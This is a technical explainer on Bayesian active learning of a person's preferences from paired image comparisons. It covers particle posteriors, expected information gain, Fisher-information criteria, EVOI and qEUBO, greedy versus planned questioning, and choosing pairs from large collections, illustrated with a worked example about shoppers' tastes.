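Computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, which hardly matters for fifty answers. The larger problem is that a flexible model needs more answers. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) encountered this in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, a study of choosing a home in Madrid. They used a Gaussian process with Laplace updates, and a language model simulated the home seekers. With 12 features per home, the process ordered 53.9% of test pairs correctly by the end. When a network first compressed the features to six numbers, accuracy rose to 60.5%. A Gaussian process over a 64-number image embedding would need even more answers.

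### A million particles

Saravanan and colleagues represent the posterior with a million candidate vectors, or particles. They first draw these particles from the uniform prior on vectors of length 1.

After each answer, the program updates the log of each particle's weight by adding the log of the answer's probability under that particle. Working with logs avoids multiplying many small numbers. The program then resamples by drawing a million particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. If the running example used 1,000 particles, with 250 for each taste, picking A over C would leave about 440 particles each for East and South and 60 each for North and West.

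All particles now have equal weight, but many are exact copies. To restore variety, the program moves each one 100 times with a projected Langevin step:

v ← normalise(v + (ε/2) P g + √ε P η)

The gradient g points in the direction that increases the log of the posterior fastest. The random vector η has standard normal entries, and the step size ε is 0.0001. P removes the part of a vector that points along v, since that part would only change v's length. "Normalise" scales the result back to length 1.

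After the shopper picks A over C, the gradient for a particle at East is the sharpness, times the probability of the answer that didn't occur, times the difference between the embeddings: 2 × 0.119 × (1, −1) = (0.238, −0.238). P removes the first component, because East points along that axis, and leaves (0, −0.238). The particle therefore drifts south, where picking A over C is even more probable. The random term keeps the particles from all gathering at the peak.

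The gradient has to include every answer so far, because moves based on only the latest one would gradually erase what the program had learned before. In 64 dimensions, the random term alone would carry a particle about 43 degrees from its starting point in 100 moves, so copies of it separate quickly. The program accepts every move without a correction, which leaves a small error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

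All this takes little compute because the encoder runs only once for each image shown. The program stores the embedding, so scoring an image for a particle only requires multiplying two lists of 64 numbers. With pairs, round 50 would require five billion small calculations (a million particles × 100 moves × 50 past answers). That is roughly a trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second. Saravanan and colleagues put the memory for a million 64-number particles at 244 mebibytes.

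### Collapse, and confidence in the wrong vector

Without the moves, the program would run out of distinct particles. A perfectly reliable answer that splits the particles evenly rules out half of them, so about twenty such answers would leave only one of the original million (about 2²⁰).

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The w's are the weights, rescaled to add up to 1. The result is N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. For the four probabilities in the table, it is 2.5 out of 4. According to *General Bayesian inference schemes in infinite mixture models* (2017), a popular rule is to resample when the result drops below half the number of particles.

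But resampling makes the weights equal again, so the figure returns to its maximum even if every particle is a copy of the same vector. It is safer to count the distinct vectors too. Methods that can reject a move also need enough attempts. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) describes a method that makes one trial move per particle, then uses the acceptance rate to decide how many more to make. If 30% of moves succeed, 13 attempts give each particle a 99% chance of moving at least once.

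The posterior can also narrow around a wrong vector even when all the calculations are correct. Suppose the program asks a shopper ten times to choose between A and C, and the shopper has no preference and flips a coin each time. There is about a 75% chance that the split will be six to four or more uneven. Six choices of A and four of C would make East 55 times as probable as North.

Something similar happened when Saravanan and colleagues used direct optimisation to search for faces. After 50 rounds the posterior had collapsed around an incorrect value, because the choice model treated meaningless answers to noise images as real evidence. When the simulated witness instead answered exactly as the choice model assumed, even for images that looked like noise, the program got close to the target. So the update itself worked, and more particles wouldn't have fixed the failure.

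In this situation, a narrow posterior and a high effective sample size don't show that the estimate is accurate. A late rise in EIG can be a sign of trouble. EIG normally falls as the posterior narrows, but it began to rise again late in another of their experiments, where the program had to locate two signal sources and its model of the sensor was wrong in some places. A more direct check is to compare the program's predictions with the shopper's answers. If the program is 90% sure of its predictions and the shopper agrees with only 60% of them, the posterior is overconfident.

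The remedy for stray clicks, a small chance of a random answer, also helps a little here. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use it for rankings that combine many people's judgements, but their formula also works for one person:

P(A over B) = q × (Bradley-Terry probability) + (1 − q) × ½

A person gives a considered answer with probability q and guesses otherwise. If q is 0.9, no single answer can favour one vector over another by more than 19 to 1, however high the sharpness is. For the shopper with the coin, allowing for guesses only lowers the ratio from 55 to 29.

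### Choosing the prior

With a uniform prior, the program uses the first answers to learn things it could perhaps have known already. A more specific prior makes those answers unnecessary if it is right, but if it is wrong, the person has to give extra answers to correct it. For example, suppose the program starts with 97% on East and 1% on each of the other tastes, but the shopper's taste is West. After the shopper picks B over A, East still has the highest probability.

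Eichelbeck and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply a better starting point by interviewing the user. They compared three ways of setting a weight for each feature of a home. In the first, the language model stated the weights directly. In the second, it only ranked the features by importance, and the program drew random weights that tended to be larger for higher-ranked features. The third used a fixed set of weights that the researchers wrote by hand. In each case, the program used the weights to answer five random comparisons itself, then asked the simulated user 25 questions.

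| Source of the starting weights | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model states weights | 48.8% |
| Language model ranks features | 61.3% |
| Fixed weights | 60.5% |

Stating weights directly did no better than random ordering, which scored 49.2%, and 25 answers from the user didn't correct this. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident, wrong prior. They report in their abstract that the ranking method improved accuracy by 25%, which matches its lead over the directly stated weights. It beat the fixed weights by less than one percentage point, with a margin of error of 2.4 points on each figure. The runs with fixed weights also searched a wider range of homes, so even this difference may not come from the prior.

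The fixed weights may have done well because they favoured low prices, which probably suited all four types of simulated user. A more varied group of real people might gain more from an interview. But the entries of an image embedding have no names, so a language model could not rank them as it would named attributes such as price.

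## Calculating how much a pair would tell

Before the shopper answers, the program can already work out how probable each answer is and how much uncertainty it would leave. Expected information gain (EIG), the average drop in entropy, combines the two:

EIG = H(v) − average over answers of H(v | answer)

H(v) is the entropy of the current distribution over preference vectors, and H(v | answer) is the entropy after updating on the answer. The average weights each answer by its probability. For A against C in the running example, H(v) is 2 bits and either answer would leave 1.527 bits, so EIG is 0.473 bits.

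### Measuring the answer instead of the taste

This formula is slow to use directly. Fifty images make 1,225 pairs with two possible answers each, so the program would have to compute 2,450 hypothetical posteriors to choose one pair. It would also have to estimate the entropy of each posterior from samples, which is hard to do without bias when each vector has 64 numbers.

Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. The average drop in entropy equals the average of log₂ [posterior(v) / prior(v)] over all tastes and answers, where the prior is the distribution just before the answer. Bayes' rule makes that ratio equal to P(answer | v) / P(answer), so:

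EIG = average of [log₂ P(answer | v) − log₂ P(answer)]

EIG = H(answer) − average over v of H(answer | v)

Every entropy in the last line describes an answer, and an answer to a pair has only two possible values. If the program expects A with probability p, the entropy is:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(answer) is the predictive entropy, the uncertainty in the program's prediction of what the shopper will pick. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the shopper's taste were known. This remaining uncertainty comes from the shopper's inconsistency, so resolving it reveals nothing about their taste.

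*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) called this form of EIG Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. A pair has a high value when the plausible tastes give confident but conflicting predictions. The program can calculate this value for any number of pairs from the current posterior alone.

The formula also limits the expected information from a question. Predictive entropy can't exceed log₂ of the number of possible answers, and the term after the minus sign can't be negative. The limit is therefore 1 bit for choosing between two images, 2 bits for picking the best of four, and log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, for ranking the best two of four. A question reaches its limit only if all answers are equally likely beforehand and the person's taste completely determines the answer.

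A third button for "about equal" raises the maximum information from a pair to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) tested such a button with simulated users comparing robot movements, and it consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

### The running example

The table gives the values for the shopper with four possible tastes, before any answers and after the shopper picks A over C.

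| When | Pair | Predictive entropy | Entropy if the taste were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A and a copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start | A and B | 1 | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| Start | A and C | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| After A over C | A and C again | 0.741 | 0.527 | 0.214 |
| After A over C | A and B | 0.900 | 0.565 | 0.335 |
| After A over C | A and D | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |

At the start, the program can't predict any of the three answers better than a coin flip, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for each. But any shopper comparing A with an exact copy of A will pick at random, so that answer gives no information about their taste.

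Comparing A with B separates East from West very well. East and West shoppers pick their favourite 98% of the time, which leaves only 0.130 bits of entropy in the answer. North and South shoppers pick at random, which leaves a full bit, so the average over the four tastes is 0.565 bits. With A and C, shoppers of all four tastes pick their favourite 88% of the time, so none of them pick at random.

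A against C isn't always the more informative pair. If the shopper's taste could point in any direction on the map with equal probability, A against B would yield about 0.57 bits and A against C about 0.41. The shopper would then be unlikely to be exactly indifferent between warm and cool, and the larger difference between A and B would make most answers more reliable. The better pair also depends on the sharpness. With the four tastes and a sharpness of 0.2, A against B yields 0.014 bits and A against C 0.007. At a sharpness of 10, A against B yields 0.5 bits and A against C almost exactly 1. The program can therefore misjudge which pair is best if it has the wrong prior or the wrong sharpness.

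After the shopper picks A over C, the same pair is still worth 0.214 bits because the first answer could have been a slip, and asking again would check it. The value has fallen by more than half because the program now gives the same answer a 79% chance.

A against B would now yield only 0.335 bits, down from 0.435. South shoppers, one of the two likeliest types, would still answer at random, and the program has nearly ruled out West. A against D is now the best choice because it separates East and South, the two types that the earlier answer left equally likely. East and North shoppers usually pick A, while West and South shoppers usually pick D. Either answer yields another 0.473 bits.

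### Estimating EIG from samples

With four tastes, the program can average over all of them. With a 64-number preference vector, it averages over samples from the posterior, such as the million particles of Saravanan and colleagues. For each pair, it does the following:

1. For each sampled vector vₘ, calculate pₘ, the probability that a person with that taste would pick the first image.
2. Average these probabilities to get p̄, the program's own prediction.
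3. Calculate h(p̄), the predictive entropy.
4. Calculate h(pₘ) for each sample and subtract the average from h(p̄).

In one line, with M samples:

EIG ≈ h(p̄) − [h(p₁) + … + h(p_M)] / M

Rainforth and colleagues give the general version for any small set of answers, which adds up one such term per answer. The estimate for a pair always lies between 0 and 1 bit. It tends to be slightly too low because h curves downwards, so random error in p̄ lowers h(p̄) on average. This bias is at most about 0.72/M bits, which is less than 0.01 bits with 100 samples. Random error is a bigger problem than bias with so few samples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

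The program can score each image once per sample and reuse that score in every pair containing the image. With fifty images and a million samples, this takes 50 million scores, compared with 2.45 billion if the program scored both images separately for each of the 1,225 pairs.

Answers on a continuous scale are much harder to handle. If the shopper moves a slider to show how much they prefer one shoe, the program can't list every possible position. It has to simulate some positions and use another batch of samples to estimate how probable each one was. Making the typical error ten times smaller with this nested method usually takes at least a thousand times as much computing, while a hundred times is enough for two-way answers.

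For a Gaussian process with probit choices, Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that needs no samples. Let μ be the expected difference between the two images' scores and σ² the variance of that difference, with scores scaled so that the sharpness is 1:

EIG ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − [C / √(σ² + C²)] × exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²)))

C is √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. When the images' expected scores are equal, μ is 0, and the pair is worth 0.28 bits if σ is 1 and 0.67 bits if σ is 3. If σ is also 0, there is no uncertainty left about whether the images are equally good, so the pair is worth 0 bits, even though the answer is unpredictable. When μ and σ are both 3, the pair is worth 0.45 bits, since the answer is partly predictable.

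The formula is very accurate, but it relies on a normal approximation to the posterior. Houlsby and colleagues tested how much information a program loses by choosing its questions with such approximations, compared with extensive sampling, on a standard cancer classification data set. The loss was 0.16% of the information available from the best question with the formula alone, about 7.5% with expectation propagation, and about 42% with the Laplace approximation. A poor approximation can therefore worsen both the estimate and the choice of questions. The losses may differ for preferences, since this was one data set with a different kind of question.

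### Uncertainty that no answer can remove

The term after the minus sign matters because answers are much noisier for some image pairs than for others. People are consistent when the score difference is large and erratic when it is small. If the noise were the same for every question, the term would be constant, and the program could drop it and ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict, which statisticians call maximum entropy sampling. In the running example, a program that used maximum entropy sampling would rate A against its copy as highly as A against D, even after the first answer.

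Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial data set with a block of random answers along the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly there because it doesn't account for how noisy a question is, while BALD learned to avoid the block. On many real data sets the two methods did equally well, and Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those data had little noise. They also tried three preference tasks, but made them from tables of numbers, so the answers didn't come from people. BALD occasionally did badly in the first few rounds, when the model had too little data. As a remedy, they suggest choosing the first few questions at random.

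Volume removal has a similar flaw. When the shopper picked A over C, the products in the update added up to 0.5, so the answer had removed half of the total before the rescaling. A program that uses volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected removal. If it expects the first image with probability p, the expected removal is:

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This value, like predictive entropy, is largest when p is one half, so the two rules always rank pairs in the same order when there are only two possible answers. Pairing A with a copy of itself gets the maximum value, even though the answer halves the probability of every taste and rescaling then restores the original probabilities.

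Bıyık and colleagues proved that under volume removal, a question with identical options is always an optimal question, however many options it has. The rule had still worked well in earlier robotics research. They say this is because the optimisation is difficult, so programs usually settled on some other question before they found one with identical options, which would have been useless. A better optimiser would have made the results worse. EIG gives identical options the lowest possible value.

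They also describe questions that are too hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible. A perfect judge's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the speeds, but a person can't tell the two movements apart. EIG accounts for this through the choice model, so it gives higher scores to comparisons that people can answer.

In the user study, 15 people judged simulated movements and 12 judged those of a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by EIG, in random order, without knowing which were which. They found the EIG questions significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from EIG questions. But volume removal, the baseline, has a known defect. In separate tests with simulated users, EIG questions produced only slightly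 fewer wrong answers than random ones, so the gain in ease over random pairs may be small.

### Designs based on Fisher information

An older family of criteria uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to small changes in the unknown quantity. For a Bradley-Terry choice between two images with weighted-sum scores, it is a matrix:

Fisher information = w x xᵀ, where w = β² p(1 − p)

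Here x is the difference between the two images' embeddings, and p is the probability of picking the first image under the program's current best estimate of the preference vector. A pair is informative if p is close to 0.5 and the embeddings are far apart. If the images are identical, x is zero, so the pair's value is zero.

A matrix has to become a single number before a program can rank pairs by it, and the different ways of doing so have letters for names. Write Σ for the current covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty about the vector. Machine Learning from Human Preferences' *Elicitation*, a textbook chapter, gives the gains for D- and A-optimality in closed form:

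| Criterion | Aim | Gain from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Shrink the volume of the region of plausible vectors | log(1 + w xᵀΣx) |
| A-optimal | Shrink the average variance of the vector's entries | w xᵀΣ²x / (1 + w xᵀΣx) |

V-optimality minimises the average variance of the predicted scores over a chosen set of images, such as a shop's catalogue. It ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect those scores. If the catalogue's embeddings spread equally in all directions, V-optimality ranks pairs in the same order as A-optimality.

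These criteria are fast to compute, since each pair takes only a few multiplications with one matrix. But they describe the posterior by its shape around a single estimate, so they can overstate how much an answer would tell. Suppose the program starts from a normal prior with variance 1 in each direction of the map and its best estimate is zero. For A against B, w is 1 and xᵀΣx is 4. The predicted drop in entropy is half the D-optimal gain, with the logarithm in base 2. It comes to 1.16 bits, although an answer to a pair can yield at most 1 bit.

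The error can also make the program choose the wrong pair. Suppose a shopper has picked A over B once and B over A once. North and South then each have a probability of 47%, and the program takes North as its estimate. The vector's length is fixed, so only its direction is unknown. Near north, a small turn towards east or west changes the score difference between A and B quickly but barely changes the difference between C and D. The Fisher information for C against D is therefore zero, and the program shows A and B a third time. Calculated over the four tastes, that would give 0.06 bits, while C against D would give 0.81 bits because it would separate North from South.

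Rainforth and colleagues make the same general objection, that Fisher information depends on the quantity the experiment is meant to find. Averaging it over the prior helps, but the program then needs a prior and an update after each answer, as it would for EIG. D- and A-optimal designs are most reliable late in a session, when the posterior has a single narrow peak and a normal distribution describes it well. After fifty answers about a 64-number vector, the posterior may still not have that shape.

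### Asking in order to find a good image

EIG weights every bit equally, whether or not it would change what the shop recommends. Other criteria are meant to find a good image instead, as Brochu's sphere gallery was. *Action*, another chapter of Machine Learning from Human Preferences, calls this reward maximisation.

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines one such criterion, expected value of information (EVOI), as the expected score of the best recommendation after the answer minus that of the best recommendation now. EVOI is measured in the same units as the score instead of in bits.

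At the start of the running example, all four images have an expected score of 0. If the shopper picks A over B, A's expected score rises to 0.482, and picking B raises B's to the same value, so the pair's EVOI is 0.482. If the shopper picks A over C, the program can't distinguish East from South, and A and D tie at 0.381. EVOI is therefore higher for A against B, although A against C yields more information.

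The result depends on what the shop has in stock. If the shop also had one image halfway between A and D and another halfway between B and C, the program could recommend the image between A and D after the person chose A over C. That recommendation would have an expected score of 0.539, and asking about A and C would then have the higher EVOI too. This dependence can benefit a shop with a fixed catalogue, but the best question could change with next season's catalogue.

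EVOI takes much more computation than EIG. To value one pair, the program must find the best recommendation for each possible answer, which can mean searching the entire catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues calculate that the computation for one pair grows with the number of items times the number of samples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, propose a cheaper criterion, the expected utility of the best option:

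qEUBO(A, B) = expected value of the larger of s(A) and s(B)

They proved that if people always pick the higher-scoring option, a pair with the highest qEUBO also has the highest EVOI. The best pair to ask about is then the best pair to offer someone who can choose one of the two. With Bradley-Terry choices, this is only approximately true. After a question about a pair chosen by qEUBO, the expected score of the recommendation falls short of what perfectly reliable answers would allow by at most 0.28 divided by the sharpness, which is 0.14 at a sharpness of 2.

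After the shopper has picked A over C, qEUBO also distinguishes the pair A and D from the pair B and C, which EIG doesn't. A minus D and C minus B are the same vector, (1, 1), so both pairs have an EIG of 0.473 and the same EVOI. But the program now predicts that the shopper likes warm or plain images, and B is cool while C is ornate. The qEUBO is therefore 0.881 for A and D and 0.119 for B and C. A shopper who may stop as soon as a good shoe appears would be better off seeing A and D.

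In simulated tests with up to 150 questions about pairs, qEUBO found better options than its rivals on all but one problem. One rival, a version of expected improvement, did well at first but stalled because it avoided showing the current favourite again. A program that can only ask for comparisons needs to show the favourite to find out whether another option is better. Another rival chose the question that would give the most information about which option is best, which is EIG with a narrower target. Astudillo and colleagues note that its calculation requires a difficult approximation, so its weaker results may not be due to the target. They also reached good options in fewer questions when each question offered four options instead of two.

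### One question at a time

All of these rules are greedy, meaning that they choose each pair as if it were the last. A program that planned ahead would also take into account what it could ask after each answer. Vendrov and colleagues point out that the full problem is a sequential decision problem, but they choose one question at a time because it is simpler. The computation needed for planning grows quickly. To look one question further ahead, a program with 1,225 pairs would have to evaluate every possible second pair after each of the two answers to every possible first pair, which takes about three million calculations.

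The expected gains of the individual rounds add up to the expected gain of the whole session, so a greedy program at least works towards the right total. For a finite set of questions, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a greedy sequence is at least 63% as informative as the best sequence of the same length, and at least 95% as informative as the best sequence a third as long. But their proof relies on a theorem about choosing a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't compare greedy choice with the best plan that adapts to the answers.

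An example shows what greedy choice can miss. Suppose a shopper is either a boot person or a sandal person, and prefers either black or brown. All four combinations are equally likely. A boot person cares about the colour of boots but chooses between two sandals at random, and a sandal person does the reverse. When comparing a boot with a sandal, shoppers click on the type they don't prefer 12% of the time.

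Comparing a boot with a sandal initially gives 0.47 bits of information. Comparing a black boot with a brown boot gives 0.50, because half of all shoppers give a fully reliable answer. The greedy program therefore starts with the two boots, then shows two sandals, and gains 1.0 bit in total. Starting with the boot and sandal would have shown which kind of shoe to use for the colour question. That second question would then have given 0.88 bits, for a total of 1.35.

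Bıyık and colleagues propose a stopping rule that gives each question a cost in bits and ends the session when no question's EIG exceeds its cost. In the same example, with a cost of 0.6 bits per question, the program would stop before asking anything, although two well-planned questions would gain 1.35 bits for a total cost of 1.2. Their proof that the rule is optimal assumes that a question can't become more valuable later, which is true on average for a fixed question but not for one that depends on an earlier answer. The rule may still be useful in practice as a sign that more questions would add little information.

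Recently, researchers have trained neural networks to plan ahead. Before anyone uses the system, the network trains on simulated people to learn a policy, a rule that chooses the next question based on the questions and answers so far. Most of these networks learn to maximise the information from the whole session. They also respond almost instantly because they don't need to compute a posterior between rounds.

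*TESTBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of this kind on eight simulated tasks, with each method trained for 12 hours. Two tasks resemble preference elicitation. In one, a person makes 20 choices between some money now and 100 units of money later. In the other, a person compares two baskets of goods ten times and answers with a slider, so a single answer can yield more than one bit. The table shows the results, converted to bits.

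| Method | Money now or later | Two baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Best fixed list of questions | 3.7 | 16.2 |
| ALINE | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| RL-BOED | 6.1 | 21.6 |

Adapting to the answers clearly helps on both tasks. The money task is the better guide to image pairs because it uses two-way choices. On it, a good policy obtained more than twice as much information as random questions, but only about a third of a bit per answer.

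The benefit of planning is less clear. Kerrigan and colleagues describe ALINE as myopic because its training rewards each question only for its immediate gain. It came within half a bit of Deep Adaptive Design, which is trained on the whole session, on the money task and did better on the baskets. But ALINE differs from the other methods in several ways, and the benchmark doesn't include a program that computes EIG and picks the best question each time, so the results can't show how much planning would add to the ordinary loop.

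ALINE did worst on three tasks with moving objects. In one of them, the program has to work out the mass of a pole by pushing the cart it stands on. While the pole is upright, a push reveals nothing about its mass, so the program has to tilt it first and learn from later pushes. ALINE gained no more information on this task than random pushes did. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that its limited choice of candidate designs may also have hurt its performance. Planning probably matters less for image pairs, because showing someone a pair of shoes shouldn't change their taste the way a push moves a pole. The boot and sandal example shows that planning can still help, though.

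A policy that plans also needs the number of remaining questions as an input. In a task about locating two hidden signal sources, Deep Adaptive Design gained 20.7 bits when its network received the number of the current round. Without it, the gain was 8.2 bits, less than the 12.0 bits from random measurements. A greedy program would choose the same question with one round left as with forty.

More information didn't always lead to better estimates. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the person's characteristics from each method's questions and answers. For the baskets, ALINE gained about five bits more than the best fixed list, but the estimates from its questions and answers had 60% larger error. Some of this may be due to the separate network, which had to learn from the raw answers. The measure of error also matters, because a bit about one characteristic can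 reduce the average error much more than a bit about another.

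## Picking pairs from a fixed collection, and the gain over random pairs

A pool of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 images make 499,500 pairs. Finding the pair with the highest EIG using a million particles would require calculating about 500 billion choice probabilities before every question. With 1,000 particles, it would require about 500 million, which is manageable while the shopper waits. But a shop with 100,000 images has about five billion pairs, too many to search even with 1,000 particles.

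The simplest way to avoid calculating EIG for every pair is to calculate it for a random sample and show the best pair in that sample. Canal and colleagues did this in their food simulations, where 10,000 foods made almost 50 million pairs. The sample doesn't have to grow with the pool. If the program draws 500 pairs, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them belongs to the best 1%, whether the pool holds thousands of pairs or billions. The program will usually miss the single best pair, but that only matters if a few pairs are far better than all the others. In *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024) studied how to put images in order with few comparisons. In one experiment they evaluated only a sample of the pairs in each round and saw no noticeable change in the results.

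### A pair as a cut through the space of tastes

The program can also find promising pairs with a rule that needs little computation. Canal and colleagues propose a geometric one. Their model represents a person's taste as an ideal point on the same map as the images. For any two images, a boundary separates the tastes closer to the first from the tastes closer to the second. It crosses the line joining the images at its midpoint, at right angles. On a flat map the boundary is a line, and in 64 dimensions it is a flat surface with 63 dimensions. The program can infer from the shopper's answer which side of the boundary their taste is probably on. People whose taste lies close to the boundary choose almost at random.

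In the running example, the cut between A and B runs north to south. The tastes North and South lie exactly on it, which is why those shoppers flip a coin. The cut between A and C runs from south-west to north-east and has East and South on A's side. (All these cuts pass through the centre of the map because the four images have vectors of the same length. If lengths vary, a cut can be anywhere.)

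A good cut divides the posterior evenly. After the shopper picks A over C, East and South hold 88% of the probability. Both are on the same side of the A–C cut, so asking about A and C again would mostly confirm the program's current estimate. The A–D cut separates East from South.

A pair's dividing line should also cut across the direction in which the posterior is widest. Suppose the program knows fairly well how ornate the shopper likes things, but not how warm, so its posterior is a long ellipse from west to east. A north–south line and an east–west line through the middle both split the ellipse evenly. Most of the plausible tastes lie far from the north–south line, so most shoppers would answer that pair reliably. Nearly all of them lie close to the east–west line, so answers to that pair would be less reliable. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 3 for the north–south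 pair and 0.6 for the east–west pair, the formula from Houlsby and colleagues gives an expected information gain of 0.67 bits for the first and 0.13 bits for the second.

Canal and colleagues turn this into a value for each pair:

value = β √(aᵀΣa) − λ |p̄ − ½|

Here a is twice the difference between the two embeddings, Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior, β is the sharpness, p̄ is the predicted probability of the first image and λ is a constant that the user has to tune. The first term rewards a wide posterior across the cut and the second penalises an uneven split. This rule saves little time, because the program still needs samples to calculate p̄ for every pair. A second rule replaces that term with a cheaper one:

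value = β √(aᵀΣa) − λ × (distance from the cut to the posterior mean)

The program calculates the mean and the covariance once per round, then does only a little arithmetic for each pair. With 64-number vectors, calculating EIG takes about 16 times as much work as this rule if the program uses 1,000 samples, and about 16,000 times as much if it uses a million.

A cut through the mean doesn't always split the posterior evenly, but Canal and colleagues show that when the posterior is very wide across the cut, the less likely answer still has a probability of at least about 36%, and the pair provides at least about 0.95 bits of information. In the food simulations, both rules located people's tastes about as accurately as EIG did.

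### Filters and batches for crowds

In a related problem, researchers who measure image quality show many judges different versions of a picture, for instance compressed in different ways, and want one quality score per version. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called ASAP. It estimates a separate score for each image rather than a preference vector, so it can't rank an image that nobody has compared.

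ASAP filters out pairs whose answer is nearly certain. For each pair, it takes the predicted probability of the less likely answer and divides it by the highest such probability among the pairs that contain the same image. The result is the chance that ASAP will calculate that pair's EIG. If an image is in one evenly matched pair, ASAP always evaluates that pair, but it evaluates a 99:1 pair with the same image only about one time in fifty. At the start all the scores are equal, so the filter removes nothing. Later it reduced computation by up to 80% without making the estimated scores less accurate.

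The same filter would work with a preference vector, but it would let some useless pairs through. A pair of nearly identical boots, for example, has a 50:50 prediction but almost no EIG, so the program would spend time on it before rejecting it.

ASAP also chooses many pairs at once, so that many judges can work in parallel. It does this with a minimum spanning tree, as the earlier method Hybrid-MST did. A spanning tree is a set of pairs that connects all the images, directly or through other images, without any loops. For n images it always has n − 1 pairs. The program gives each pair a weight of 1/EIG and picks the tree with the lowest total weight. Every image then appears in at least one comparison per batch. When Mikhailiuk and colleagues chose one pair at a time instead, some images were compared far more often than others and the scores became less accurate.

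The tree makes much less sense for a single shopper. A tree over 1,000 images has 999 pairs, about twenty times more than the shopper will answer, and the program chooses all of them before seeing the first reply. Some of the pairs can also be redundant. At the start of the running example, A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D tie for the highest EIG, at 0.473 bits, and a minimum spanning tree contains three of them. But A–C and B–D give the same information, since East and South shoppers usually pick A in the first and D in the second. So do A–D and B–C. Any three of the four therefore include a repeat, which would have an EIG of only 0.214 bits if the program asked it straight after the original. ASAP has no such duplicates, because it treats the images' scores as unrelated.

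### Computing an ideal pair, then looking for real images near it

A program can also work out the best pair as if it could show any image, then look for real images close to that pair. Nadagouda and colleagues call their version Info-Synth. It is based on a different assumption about how people answer.

With squared-distance scores and a constant sharpness, answers become more reliable the farther apart two images are, so the program tends to show extreme opposites. Nadagouda and colleagues think that people compare best at a moderate distance. In their response model, the noise in a person's impression of an item grows with the item's squared distance from their ideal point. With D(A) and D(B) for the two squared distances:

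P(A over B) = F( [D(B) − D(A)] / (σ₀ √(D(A)² + D(B)²)) )

F is an S-shaped curve such as the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a shopper's ideal heel is 5.5 cm high and σ₀ is 0.3.

| Heels shown | Picks the closer one |
|---|---|
| 4.95 cm and 5.05 cm | 71% |
| 4.5 cm and 5.5 cm | 97% |
| 0 cm and 10 cm | 71% |

The first two heels are almost the same. In the last row, neither shoe is close to what the shopper wants, so small differences between them matter little. Bradley-Terry can't produce this pattern, because the difference between the two scores is largest in the last row. Nadagouda and colleagues say people typically behave this way but cite no measurements. The pattern seems plausible for shoes, but someone who hates high heels could probably choose the flat pair easily.

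If the posterior is a normal distribution, the midpoint of the ideal pair under this model is the posterior mean, and the two images lie on opposite sides of it along the direction in which the posterior is widest. This gives the same cut that Canal and colleagues recommend. The program only has to search for one number, the best distance between the images.

The pool probably doesn't contain the ideal pair. Replacing each ideal image with the nearest real one can work badly, because the two errors may combine to tilt the cut or bring the images too close together. One remedy is to choose both images together. Near its maximum, EIG falls roughly with the square of the distance from the ideal pair, but much faster in some directions than in others. The program calculates this curvature, uses it to measure how far each real pair is from the ideal one, and calculates EIG only for the nearest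 pairs. When there are many dimensions and the curvature takes too long to compute, the program can use a simpler score, which adds how far the real pair's midpoint is from the posterior mean to how far the difference between its images is from the ideal difference.

The 2026 tests used synthetic data, text summaries and a simulated robot, not images. On synthetic items with ten numbers each, picking neighbours of each half of a pair separately worked as well as an exhaustive search with 500 items, but stopped improving with only 100. The curvature method matched the exhaustive search in both cases and took less time. For one user's preferences among summaries of Reddit posts, with 128 numbers per summary, the simpler score was faster than the exhaustive search and came close to its accuracy. For the robot, which had to follow a path, the program could use any settings, and Info-Synth did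 better than both random settings and the best of a sampled pool.

### Tests against random pairs

Some tests of these methods try to rank a fixed set of images by a quality on which judges broadly agree, such as sharpness. The answers come from a crowd and can number in the thousands. Other tests try to learn one person's preference vector from perhaps fifty answers, then use it on images outside the collection. A large gain over random pairs in the first kind of test doesn't guarantee one in the second.

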